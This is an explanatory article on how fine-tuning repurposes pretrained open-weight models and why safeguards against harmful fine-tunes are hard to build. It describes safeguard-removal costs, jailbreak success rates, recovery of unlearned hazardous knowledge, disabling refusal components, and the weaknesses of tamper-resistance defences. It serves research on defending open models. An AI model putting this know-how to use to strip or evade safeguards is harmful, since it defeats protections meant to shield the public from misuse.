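# Fine-tuning as a way to repurpose pretrained models, and why specific fine-tunes are hard to block

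## How fine-tuning repurposes a pretrained model

Fine-tuning means further training an AI model that has already been trained. The first round, pretraining, is long and expensive and covers a broad range of text or images. Fine-tuning is short, uses a much smaller dataset and fits the model to a particular job. Developers now mostly fine-tune because adapting someone else's pretrained model costs a small fraction of building one.

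If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the numbers inside it, run them and change them, so the original developer can't control what it is fine-tuned to do. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a beneficial and a harmful example. A downloaded language model can be adapted into a better educational tool, and an oppressive government can adapt the same model to identify dissidents. One person has already fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan, most of them toxic or hateful, and used it to post there. To publish a model and still prevent such uses, a developer would have to block certain fine-tunes while allowing all others. No known method does this reliably, partly because of how training works.

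### Training, one step at a time

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The formula's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inkling, an open-weight model that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights.

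To adjust the weights, the developer first needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard interpretation of this loss as the length of the message needed to tell the right answer to someone who has the same model, which is shorter when the model predicts well.

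To lower the loss, gradient descent calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch of text. The size of each step is the slope multiplied by the learning rate. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, but if it is too large, the weights overshoot the low point and the loss can rise.

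Pretraining runs this loop over a huge amount of data, 45 trillion tokens for Inkling. Fine-tuning runs the same loop from a better starting point. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the choices in fine-tuning by stage: whether to keep all the pretrained weights or scramble the last layers first, which weights to update, and how to update them (the optimizer, which is the exact update rule, plus the learning rate, batch size and number of steps). A complete set of these choices, together with the data, is an adaptation procedure.

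### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and its loss on some task is ½(*w* − 1)². The task goes best at *w* = 1, and pretraining left the weight there. The developer would rather the model did not do this task, so before release a safeguard (any measure built into a model to prevent harmful use) moved *w* to 0. Somebody downloads the model and fine-tunes it. The slope of this loss is *w* − 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 each step is

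new *w* = *w* − 0.5 × (*w* − 1)

and the error, the distance between *w* and 1, halves every time. The weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875. After five steps the error is 1/32, or about 0.03, and the safeguard has all but disappeared.

If a defender moves the weight to −9, ten times as far from 1 as before, the attacker then needs nine steps. The slope there is ten times as steep, so the first step alone covers five units.

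| Starting distance from *w* = 1 | Steps until the error is 1/32 or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 |

The same holds for any loss that curves upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that, with a suitable learning rate, each step multiplies the bound on the error by a fixed factor below one, so each further tenfold reduction takes about the same number of extra steps. An earlier textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), notes that this exponential convergence holds from any starting point.

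Real models have billions of weights, and their loss is not a simple bowl shape. The example shows only why distance is a weak barrier, and it makes distance look weaker than the theory for messier losses does. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bounds for smooth losses that lack the bowl's minimum curvature. Under these bounds, the number of steps that guarantees success grows in proportion to the distance or to its square, so an attacker who has to move the weights ten times as far could in principle need ten or a hundred times as many steps.

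The case against relying on the distance between the pretrained weights and the harmful solution is mostly empirical. Pretrained weights are already close to good weights for most particular tasks, and methods that deliberately push them away from the harmful solution have not worked. The same analysis also includes the curvature of the loss, which limits how large a learning rate the attacker can use. Some defences try to raise this curvature.

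### Why so little training is enough

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the expensive part of training is already done. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward. A fine-tuned model inherits all of it. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman, Thinking Machines Lab) compares roughly a terabit of weights with the gigabit or even megabit of data used in the later stages of training.

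In a demonstration at the launch of Inkling, the model wrote and ran a fine-tuning job on itself so that it would answer without using the letter "e". The job took 96 training steps, and the whole pipeline, including evaluation, finished in about 27 minutes. The example may make fine-tuning look easier than it usually is, because Thinking Machines Lab chose it and sells a fine-tuning service, and style constraints are among the easiest things to instil. Still, anyone who wanted the same result without a pretrained model would first have to train one to write English.

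Memory is the larger obstacle. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the computer has to store each weight's gradient and some running averages that the optimizer uses, often at higher precision than the weight itself. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. The weights of a language model sit in large tables (matrices), and LoRA freezes each table *W* and trains a small addition to it:

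*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as *W* but comes from far fewer adjustable numbers. In practice, a constant also scales the product. The rank is the width of *B*, which equals the height of *A*. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 1, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead. For a whole model of 8 billion weights, LoRA at rank 1 trains about 3 million numbers.

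The saving in computation is more modest. For each table, a step of full fine-tuning does three equally large multiplications: one to run the input forward, one to pass the slopes back to earlier layers, and one to find the slope for every entry of the table. LoRA skips the third because the table does not change, but adds a little work for *A* and *B*, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the original computation.

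In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. They found that LoRA performed substantially worse at its usual low ranks but preserved more of the model's other abilities. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than is typical for LoRA. In later experiments, Schulman found no gap on small and medium datasets, provided that LoRA was applied to all layers and had enough trainable parameters to store the information in the data. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded that capacity.

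Dataset size may explain why these results differ. If so, someone with a few thousand examples loses little by using LoRA, while someone training on a large body of new material may well reach its limit. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways even when they perform equally well on the task.

Even with LoRA, the largest open models can't be fine-tuned on a laptop. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 2 terabytes of graphics memory to run the standard version, or 600 gigabytes for a compressed one, and fine-tuning with LoRA takes slightly more memory than running the model. The fine-tuner therefore still has to rent a cluster or pay for a service. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights costs far less.

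### Bringing out and teaching

A fine-tune can elicit a capability, bringing out something the model learned in pretraining but does not readily show, or it can teach one, adding structure that the weights did not hold before. Donoway and colleagues make this distinction and say it matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with very little data and compute, whereas teaching a new one requires more information, in a more predictable amount.

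They explain that eliciting an ability takes few examples because the examples only have to select among answers the model can already give. If asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model can correctly reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of answer the user wants, without teaching the model any arithmetic. Teaching takes more examples because they have to cover every part of the task. If a task has 100 separate components and each example shows one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to show every component at least once. Until then, the model will keep failing on the components it hasn't seen.

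Donoway and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much information fine-tuning adds to a model. For each training example in the first pass through the data, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The sum of these differences is the generalizable information the model absorbed, in bits. If the answers in the dataset are random, the sum is near zero however long the training runs, because the dataset contains nothing that would help the model answer new questions.

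The most striking evidence that fine-tuning elicits abilities a model already has comes from experiments that train very few weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started with a Qwen2.5 model of 7.6 billion weights that solved 76% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They built a variant of LoRA with only 13 trainable numbers, 26 bytes in all, and trained them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Accuracy rose to 91%. On six harder mathematics tests, training 196 numbers achieved 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

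Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the skill must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues mention a suspicion that Qwen models saw similar problems in pretraining. That makes it more plausible that fine-tuning elicited an existing skill in this model, but less likely that the exact numbers apply to other models.

The training method matters too. When they trained the model to imitate written solutions, the same 13 numbers brought it only to 83%. They explain that imitation forces the model to absorb every detail of the text it copies, useful or not, while a reward carries only about one bit per attempt, all of it useful. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across several task types and model families. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full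 fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

A small medical study shows fine-tuning both eliciting knowledge a model already has and teaching it new facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used LoRA to train an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs of disease, each paired with its code (ataxia, for instance, is HP:0001251). Before training, they asked the model for every code 50 times, with some randomness in the answers, and counted a fact as latent if at least one reply was right. The model learned latent facts in 2.9 passes through the data on average, and the others in 11.4. After 20 passes, it had learned 98% of the latent facts and 70% of the rest.

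So teaching worked, only more slowly, but it barely carried over to terms left out of training. In a parallel run on gene terms, the researchers held back part of the list, and the model learned to produce the right code for just 5.8% of the held-back terms it had previously got wrong. Codes are arbitrary labels, and a skill with some pattern to it would surely carry over better. But anyone who wants to teach a model bare facts has to have those facts and write them into the training data one by one, which is a real obstacle if they are hard to come by.

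Testing a model before release may not reveal whether a capability is latent or absent, since the model fails the test in both cases. The difference shows only once someone fine-tunes the model.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers have tried to build protection into the weights at several points, and the distinction between eliciting and teaching largely predicts how well each attempt will work.

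Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer them. An attacker only has to elicit that knowledge, which a little fine-tuning can usually do.

Unlearning is training after pretraining that tries to remove specific knowledge. Whether it removes the knowledge or only hides it is an open question for each method, but early evidence suggests that it hides it. Rosati and colleagues tested a Llama model that had been trained with RMU, a well-known unlearning method. RMU had cut the model's score to 26%, about what guessing would give, on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge used as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. In one of their settings, about 30 steps of fine-tuning raised the score to 63%, which is too little training to teach a model that much biology and suggests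 that the knowledge was still there.

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model that material from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data withstand much more fine-tuning than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

Fine-tuning resistance, which many papers call tamper resistance, is the amount of fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand before it fails. Some methods train for it directly. Rosati and colleagues aim to raise the number of training steps a harmful fine-tune needs without making the model worse at what it already does. Henderson and colleagues aim for the point where an adversary would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model, and they call the attempt to reach that point task blocking.

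Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical goal is to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. The useful measure is then how much data, compute or money it takes to restore what the safeguard removed.

### The price of blocking everything

A developer who wants to make fine-tuning harder could in theory release weights that resist all further training, but this would also block useful fine-tunes. For example, the Llama model got 22 of the 800 phenotype codes right (under 3%) before fine-tuning and 72% after. Software that handles clinical text uses these codes all the time, so the original model would be useless to a hospital or research group that wanted it for this work.

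Developers who release open models count on others to fine-tune them. Inkling's model card lists fine-tuning among the reasons for releasing the weights, and it advises against using the model in medical, legal or safety-critical decisions without additional fine-tuning, validation in the relevant field and human oversight. If the model resisted every fine-tune, users could not meet the first of those conditions. A block that allowed a hospital's fine-tune but stopped an attacker's would have to distinguish between their training data, and gradient descent processes both in the same way, by calculating the slope of a loss and adjusting the weights to reduce it.

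## Who a fine-tuning-resistant model is meant to stop

No safeguard will stop everyone who might fine-tune a model, so a developer has to decide whose attempts it should withstand. In security research, a threat model describes an attacker's access, data, skill, money and goals. Henderson and colleagues assume an adversary who has the weights and searches through many adaptation procedures for the one that does best on a harmful task. A defender can make this search harder by requiring more examples, which hinders people with little data, or more training steps, which hinders people with little computing power.

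### Four people who might undo a safeguard

| Who | Access | Data | Skill and budget | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads open weights | Full and permanent | Whatever they can find, buy or write | Anything from a hobbyist to a funded team | A use the developer tried to prevent |
| Someone who holds leaked weights | Full, against the developer's wishes | The same | Little to download a leak, a lot to steal the weights | The same, often with a stronger model |
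| A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service | Uploads data but never holds the weights | Only what gets past the provider's checks | Low, because the provider runs the hardware | The same |
| A well-meaning user | Either open weights or a hosted service | Harmless examples of their own task | Ordinary | A model that does their job |

The downloader is in a strong position. They can try one procedure after another in private, and a failed attempt costs only the computing time. Once weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

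In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that removing its safeguards cost only about $1,200. Some attackers don't need to train anything, and resistance to fine-tuning adds little protection if a prompt can already get past a model's safeguards. The Anthropic team, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), used simple techniques to get past the same model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and Henderson and colleagues point out that a cleverly worded prompt is sometimes enough.

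Model weights can also leak. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to people who had agreed to its terms, but copies soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson and colleagues conclude that developers should expect weights to become public eventually. Someone who downloads leaked weights can do anything with them that they could do with openly released ones. A company that keeps its model closed relies on monitoring use and cutting off people who misuse it, and it can do neither with leaked copies. The leaked model may also be more capable than any openly available one, so protection built into its weights would matter more.

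A hosted service gives the defender more chances to stop a harmful fine-tune. The provider controls most of the fine-tuning process and can screen the data, test the finished model and close the user's account. However, researchers have got harmful fine-tunes past such checks.

A well-meaning user can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on phenotype codes might find that the codes are right but never learn that the model has become more likely to answer dangerous questions, because the hospital had no reason to ask any.

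### With and without a determined attacker

Rosati and colleagues divide these situations into two regimes. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. The developer wants it to survive ordinary fine-tuning, to prevent accidental misuse and perhaps limit its own liability. In the security regime, motivated attackers with varying skill and budgets try to defeat the safeguard.

Well-meaning users and determined attackers call for different measurements of resistance. Suppose there are ten common ways to fine-tune a model, and nine of them take 1,000 steps to undo a safeguard while the tenth takes 30. Most well-meaning users will never undo it. A determined attacker will try all ten, or read about someone who did, and can then undo the safeguard in 30 steps.

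Rosati and colleagues found something like this when they varied only the learning rate. One of the defences they tested was RepNoise, which was designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They counted the knowledge as recovered once the model scored above 60% on the biology questions of WMDP. At the lowest learning rate, the model had reached only 47% after 510 steps, but at ten times that rate it passed 60% in about 30 steps. An innocent user also has to choose a learning rate and will probably keep one that learns quickly, so this weakness counts against RepNoise in both regimes.

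The researchers' own method, which slows down all fine-tuning, suits the safety regime better, but they proved that an attacker who understands it can undo it by making the model larger. Some developers now simulate a determined attacker before they release a model.

### What people have already done

The person who fine-tuned GPT-J on 4chan posts didn't need scarce data, because the forum is public. The fine-tune mostly changed the model's tone and subject matter. Henderson and colleagues cite it as a case of fine-tuning away a model's restrictions, but GPT-J was a plain pretrained model with few to remove. A safeguard against this fine-tune would have had to stop the model from learning a style of writing.

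Some people have fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to make abusive imagery. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image, but users could delete the filter because it was separate code. Deleting it gives users access to whatever the model can already draw, whereas fine-tuning changes what the model can draw.

Such models are now easy to find. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Not all of these are fine-tunes. Researchers found in 2024 that a small part of a model can determine whether it refuses requests, and some uploaders disable that part directly.

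The platform's content policy prohibits models designed for gaining unauthorised access or writing malicious code. In early October it took down a model its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, but others with similar descriptions stayed up. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards argues that the result is simply a model that answers questions. Many people do want such a model for harmless reasons. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that these models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but publishing finished models makes them available to everyone else too.

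Sharing lowers the cost per user of removing a safeguard. If one person spends $1,200 to remove it and shares the result with 999 others, the cost is $1.20 per user, and the others only need to know how to download it. A safeguard that stops hobbyists but not experts will stop hobbyists only until an expert uploads a copy of the model without it. Sharing matters less for harms that people have reason to prepare in secret. For example, a government that fine-tunes a model to identify dissidents is unlikely to publish it.

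Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of large-scale harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the parliament. The evidence for these links varied widely. For eight members, all women, manipulated images were live on a site, while for many others the search found only a leftover listing. A search like this can't establish which model made an image, so it provides little evidence of how much of the harm comes from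 open weights.

### Attackers outside the threat model

Rosati and colleagues leave out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one. An organisation that can pretrain its own model doesn't need anyone else's weights. Protection can therefore raise an attacker's costs no higher than the cost of training from scratch, which is why Henderson and colleagues aim for that level.

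Distillation means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The copy can learn the original's general abilities without its protection, because the protection is in the original's weights. An attacker can then fine-tune the copy freely. But distillation can't pass on knowledge the original never had, so the attacker would still have to teach the copy anything that data filtering had kept out.

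It is usually cheaper to switch to another model. Henderson and colleagues raise this as a weakness of access limits: if one equally capable model is openly available, malicious actors can turn to it. The same objection applies to protecting a model's weights. In simplified form, the attacker pays

min(*R*, *A*, *S*)

where *R* is the cost of getting the harmful capability out of the protected model, *A* is the cost of getting it from an equally strong unprotected one, and *S* is the cost of starting from scratch. Raising *R* helps only until it reaches *A*. If the safeguards on an equally strong model come off for $1,200, an attacker facing a protection that costs $1 million to break will pay $1,200.

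An attacker who switches from a protected model to a weaker one loses some capability, so the value of the protection depends on how far ahead the protected model is. In mid-2026, AISI tested two leading open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks. The stronger performed about as well as closed models from February 2026, and the weaker about as well as a closed model from November 2025. If the stronger model had been impossible to fine-tune for hacking, an attacker who switched to the weaker one would have lost roughly three months of progress on such tasks. The weaker model was further behind on long simulated attacks, though AISI treats those results as weaker evidence and warns against applying any of its findings to other capabilities.

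A leaked closed model would have had a longer lead. AISI estimated that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the stronger open model about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier.

These leads don't last. Vonk reports that the open-weight model Anthropic tested in September built a complete exploit for a known browser bug in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release five months earlier, succeeded 56 times. Nobody can recall the open model's weights, so protecting another model of similar strength against hacking fine-tunes would now achieve very little.

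The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is less worried. According to Blanco (2026), he noted on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This counts against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and victims often don't know which model an attacker used.

Because people can switch models, there is much less reason to protect a model that has unprotected equals. Protecting the strongest model still makes sense, at least for the months until a rival catches up, and AISI notes that people who defend computer systems can use that time to prepare. The gap would last longer if every leading developer agreed to protect its models, but the agreement would cover only capabilities beyond those of the models already in circulation. Switching isn't a concern with well-meaning users, because they aren't trying to get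 around the protection.

### Licences, access limits and export controls

Developers and governments also have ways to restrict fine-tuning without changing the weights. A licence can forbid particular uses, as the OpenRAIL licences do with defamation, disinformation, medical advice and use by law enforcement. A hospital or an established company will probably comply. Enforcing a licence against everyone else is difficult, according to Henderson and colleagues, because violators are hard to identify, they may live where courts won't enforce it, and many developers can't afford to pursue them.

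Access limits don't depend on the user's goodwill. If a developer offers its model only through an online service, nobody can fine-tune the model privately unless its weights leak, and the developer can cut off anyone who abuses the service. But the service is expensive to run and monitor, and customers can't keep their data on their own machines.

A developer can also restrict access temporarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that one company delayed releasing its weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The company then published the weights under an MIT licence (DeepLearning.AI, 2026), which allows almost any use. The delay gave the partners a head start, but once published, the weights were no better protected than other open weights.

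Export controls restrict hardware or software. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them, which makes pretraining harder for the countries affected. Fine-tuning needs much less hardware, and in 2023 Henderson and colleagues noted that people were already running models with several billion weights on a laptop. The largest open models are now too large for laptops, so chip controls may again limit who can fine-tune them, although an attacker can rent chips elsewhere.

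Controls on software tend to be too narrow. A 2020 US rule covers programs that analyse satellite and aerial images, but only if they meet four detailed conditions, including having a graphical interface. Somebody has since adapted a general-purpose image model to analyse satellite images, using only open-source software.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban is aimed at what people build and use systems for. According to an explanatory passage in the regulation, it should not prevent developers from giving AI systems the technical capability to generate images.

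A provider, meaning whoever puts a system on the market or into service, breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make such material. The ban can also cover general-purpose systems that lack reasonable safeguards, if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes that phrase from the amended Act. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make such material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

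For open-weight models, the developer's responsibility depends largely on whether fine-tuning counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, and somebody turns a general image model into a nudification tool, the person who puts that tool on the market is responsible, not the model's developer. If it doesn't, perhaps because fine-tuning has become so cheap and routine, the developer may need safeguards that withstand it. Neither the article nor the explanatory passage mentions fine-tuning. The passage lists data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards, and it uses the state of the art as the standard for whether safeguards are adequate. It also says that corrective measures should take account of how the developer released the system, including open-source releases. The European Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle the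 question.

The ban also covers systems released as open source, according to the text of the amended Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). But the Act's obligations for users do not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, so it may not cover someone who fine-tunes a model at home and keeps the images. National criminal law may still apply.

Enforcement has begun with the services that distribute nudification apps. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission has asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. People often find these apps mainly through app stores, so this could cut off many who would never fine-tune a model themselves. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to also act against the misuse of open-weight models,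 which people can download and run without an app store.

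## Why a fine-tune is harder to block than a fixed capability

Making a model bad at a harmful task is easier than ensuring it stays bad after other people train it further. Developers can test for both, but most have tested only the released weights. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

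### The two problems written out

Let *θ* be the released weights and *M* the score on the harmful task, where a higher score means a more capable model. Removing a fixed capability means getting the score under some limit *τ*:

*M*(*θ*) ≤ *τ*

On a four-choice test such as WMDP, the limit might be just above 25%, which is what guessing gives.

Blocking a fine-tune concerns the best score an attacker can reach. Let *F* be the set of adaptation procedures the attacker can afford and *D* their data. Then

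best(*θ*) = the highest *M*(*f*(*θ*, *D*)) over all *f* in *F*

Henderson and colleagues compare this with what the same attacker could get from *r*, a model of the same design with random weights. The block works if

best(*θ*) ≤ best(*r*)

and permitted tasks still work. Without the condition on permitted tasks the problem is trivial. As Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out, a developer could simply overwrite the weights with noise.

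An attacker can always leave the weights unchanged, so *F* includes doing nothing, and a model that meets the fine-tuning condition can't score above best(*r*) as released either. Deng and colleagues describe a low score before fine-tuning as the special case in which the fine-tuning function returns the model unchanged. Blocking a fine-tune therefore includes removing the fixed capability, unless the attacker has so much data that even a random model learns the task well. In that case, best(*r*) is high, and the condition would let the released model be good at the task too. Deng and colleagues avoid this by making a low score at release a separate goal.

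A developer who sees a low score at release learns little about how the model will score after fine-tuning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares unlearning methods that had all brought a model to about 40% on WMDP. After brief training on the removed subject, the models' scores recovered at different speeds. Under stronger attacks, the score generally recovered more slowly with LOCUS, the paper's own method, than with the others, but it still rose substantially.

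### Data cost and compute cost

Henderson and colleagues measure a block by how much of the pretrained model's head start it takes away. If the attacker has few examples and can't easily get more, the head start is extra accuracy:

data advantage = best(*θ*) − best(*r*)

They average this over several dataset sizes. An ideal block brings the average to zero or below. In the following invented example, the harmful task is a yes-or-no classification, so guessing scores 50%.

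| Training examples | Pretrained model | Random start | Ideal blocked model | Data advantage before blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 18 points |
| 100 | 85% | 62% | 62% | 23 points |
| 10,000 | 93% | 91% | 91% | 2 points |

With 100 examples, an ideal block lowers the model's score from 85% to 62%, which is what a model trained from a random start would reach. A block that lowered it only to 70% would leave the attacker 8 points ahead of a random start, which Deng and colleagues would count as a partial success for the attacker.

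With 10,000 examples, a pretrained model has hardly any advantage left to remove, because a random model can learn the task from that much data. Henderson and colleagues had this problem when they tried to block a model from learning to identify the gender of a biography's subject. A random model learned the task to over 90% accuracy from only 10 examples, so they replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" so that pretraining would give an advantage they could try to remove.

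When data is plentiful, a pretrained model mainly saves computing. The compute measure therefore fixes a target score *p*:

compute advantage = *C*(*r*, *p*) − *C*(*θ*, *p*)

Here *C* is the effort needed to search through the procedures in *F* until one reaches *p*. Continuing the invented example, suppose that reaching 90% takes 50,000 training steps from a random start and 500 from the pretrained weights, an advantage of 49,500 steps. A defence that makes the attacker take 5,000 steps instead of 500 increases the effort tenfold. But starting from the pretrained model still saves 45,000 steps, or 91% of the original advantage, so the attacker has almost as much reason as before to use it.

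Requiring harmful fine-tuning to be as hard as training from a random start is a very strict standard for a large language model, since almost no attacker could train one from scratch. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) instead uses a limit on harmfulness that the defender chooses. Resistance is strong if no amount of training takes the model past the limit, and weak if getting past it takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows.

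### Permitted tasks and permitted fine-tunes

The condition that permitted tasks still work can mean two things. The first, which the immunization paper calls stability, is that the protected model does about as well as the original on those tasks without further training. The second, trainability, is that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks in about as many steps as before.

A developer can check stability by running ordinary benchmarks on one set of weights. Trainability is harder to check because it covers every harmless task somebody might later want, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, and testing each one takes a training run. The hospital that wants phenotype codes needs trainability, because the model is bad at those codes until someone fine-tunes it.

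Early work mostly aimed for stability. Henderson and colleagues mention both goals, but their experiments mainly test whether the model still makes good predictions on its permitted task. When they fine-tuned the blocked model on that task, it learned from few examples better than an ordinary pretrained model. They acknowledge that it had an advantage, because the blocking procedure had already trained it on the same task. The immunization paper makes trainability optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. It also warns that people with harmless aims would then want to undo the defence. Attackers could then use any method those people published.

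Keeping the model trainable has since become part of the standard goal. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines immunization as making a model harder to fine-tune for a target task while preserving its general capabilities and its ability to adapt to benign tasks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a defence named PATCHER and reports that the protected model remained useful for harmless fine-tuning on several benchmarks. This is encouraging, but those benchmarks cover only a small sample of what people fine-tune models for.

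### The attacker chooses last

Tamirisa and colleagues describe a contest in which the defender releases the model and then an adversary with full access to the weights attacks it within some budget, such as 500 training steps. Moving last gives the adversary an advantage. Suppose defence A holds attack 1 to 62% but lets attack 2 reach 84%, while defence B lets attack 1 reach 80% and holds attack 2 to 62%. If the defender knew which attack was coming, they could hold it to 62%. Because they have to release first, their best choice is B, and the attacker can still reach 80% by using attack 1.

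The defender can't recall the weights afterwards to fix a weakness, and attackers may know how the defence works, as Deng and colleagues assume.

A fine-tune is harder to block than a fixed capability because fine-tuning can change the model's weights, while a prompt has to work with them as they are. Acting after the release doesn't explain the difference by itself, since people who write prompts do that too.

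### Naming the task and holding the data

A defender who wants to block only one task has to specify it, and Henderson and colleagues assume that the defender also has data for it. Deciding what counts as harmful is a value judgement. Collecting the data can itself be dangerous. For example, to block fine-tuning for biological weapons, the defender would have to assemble much the same dataset that the attacker lacks.

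Even then, the attacker will probably use different examples, so the immunization paper requires a defence to generalize. The easier version of this requirement has attacker and defender draw separate examples from the same domain, while the harder version has them draw from different domains. For example, a defence built on toxic text may have to withstand training on harmful questions and answers.

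How much the PATCHER defence helps can depend heavily on the attacker's data. The researchers fine-tuned the protected model on three harmful datasets and measured how often it complied with the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. It complied 18%, 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. A model with only ordinary safety training complied 56%, 70% and 76% of the time, so PATCHER helped a great deal against the first dataset but very little against the third.

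Developers also have to specify the task when they remove a fixed capability, since unlearning needs examples of what to unlearn. But if the model stays fixed, an attacker can't change its score by choosing different data. A defender can avoid specifying a task by slowing down all fine-tuning, as Rosati and colleagues do, but this also slows down the hospital's fine-tune.

### Shared features

Harmful and permitted tasks often depend on the same parts of a model. In a toy example, a model computes one internal feature, *h*, and uses it for a permitted answer, *u* × *h*, and a harmful one, *v* × *h*. Setting *v* to zero removes the harmful answer without changing the permitted one, which is enough to remove a fixed capability. But an attacker can train *v* back up, because *h* still holds the information. To prevent that, the developer would have to damage *h*, which would also damage the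 permitted answer.

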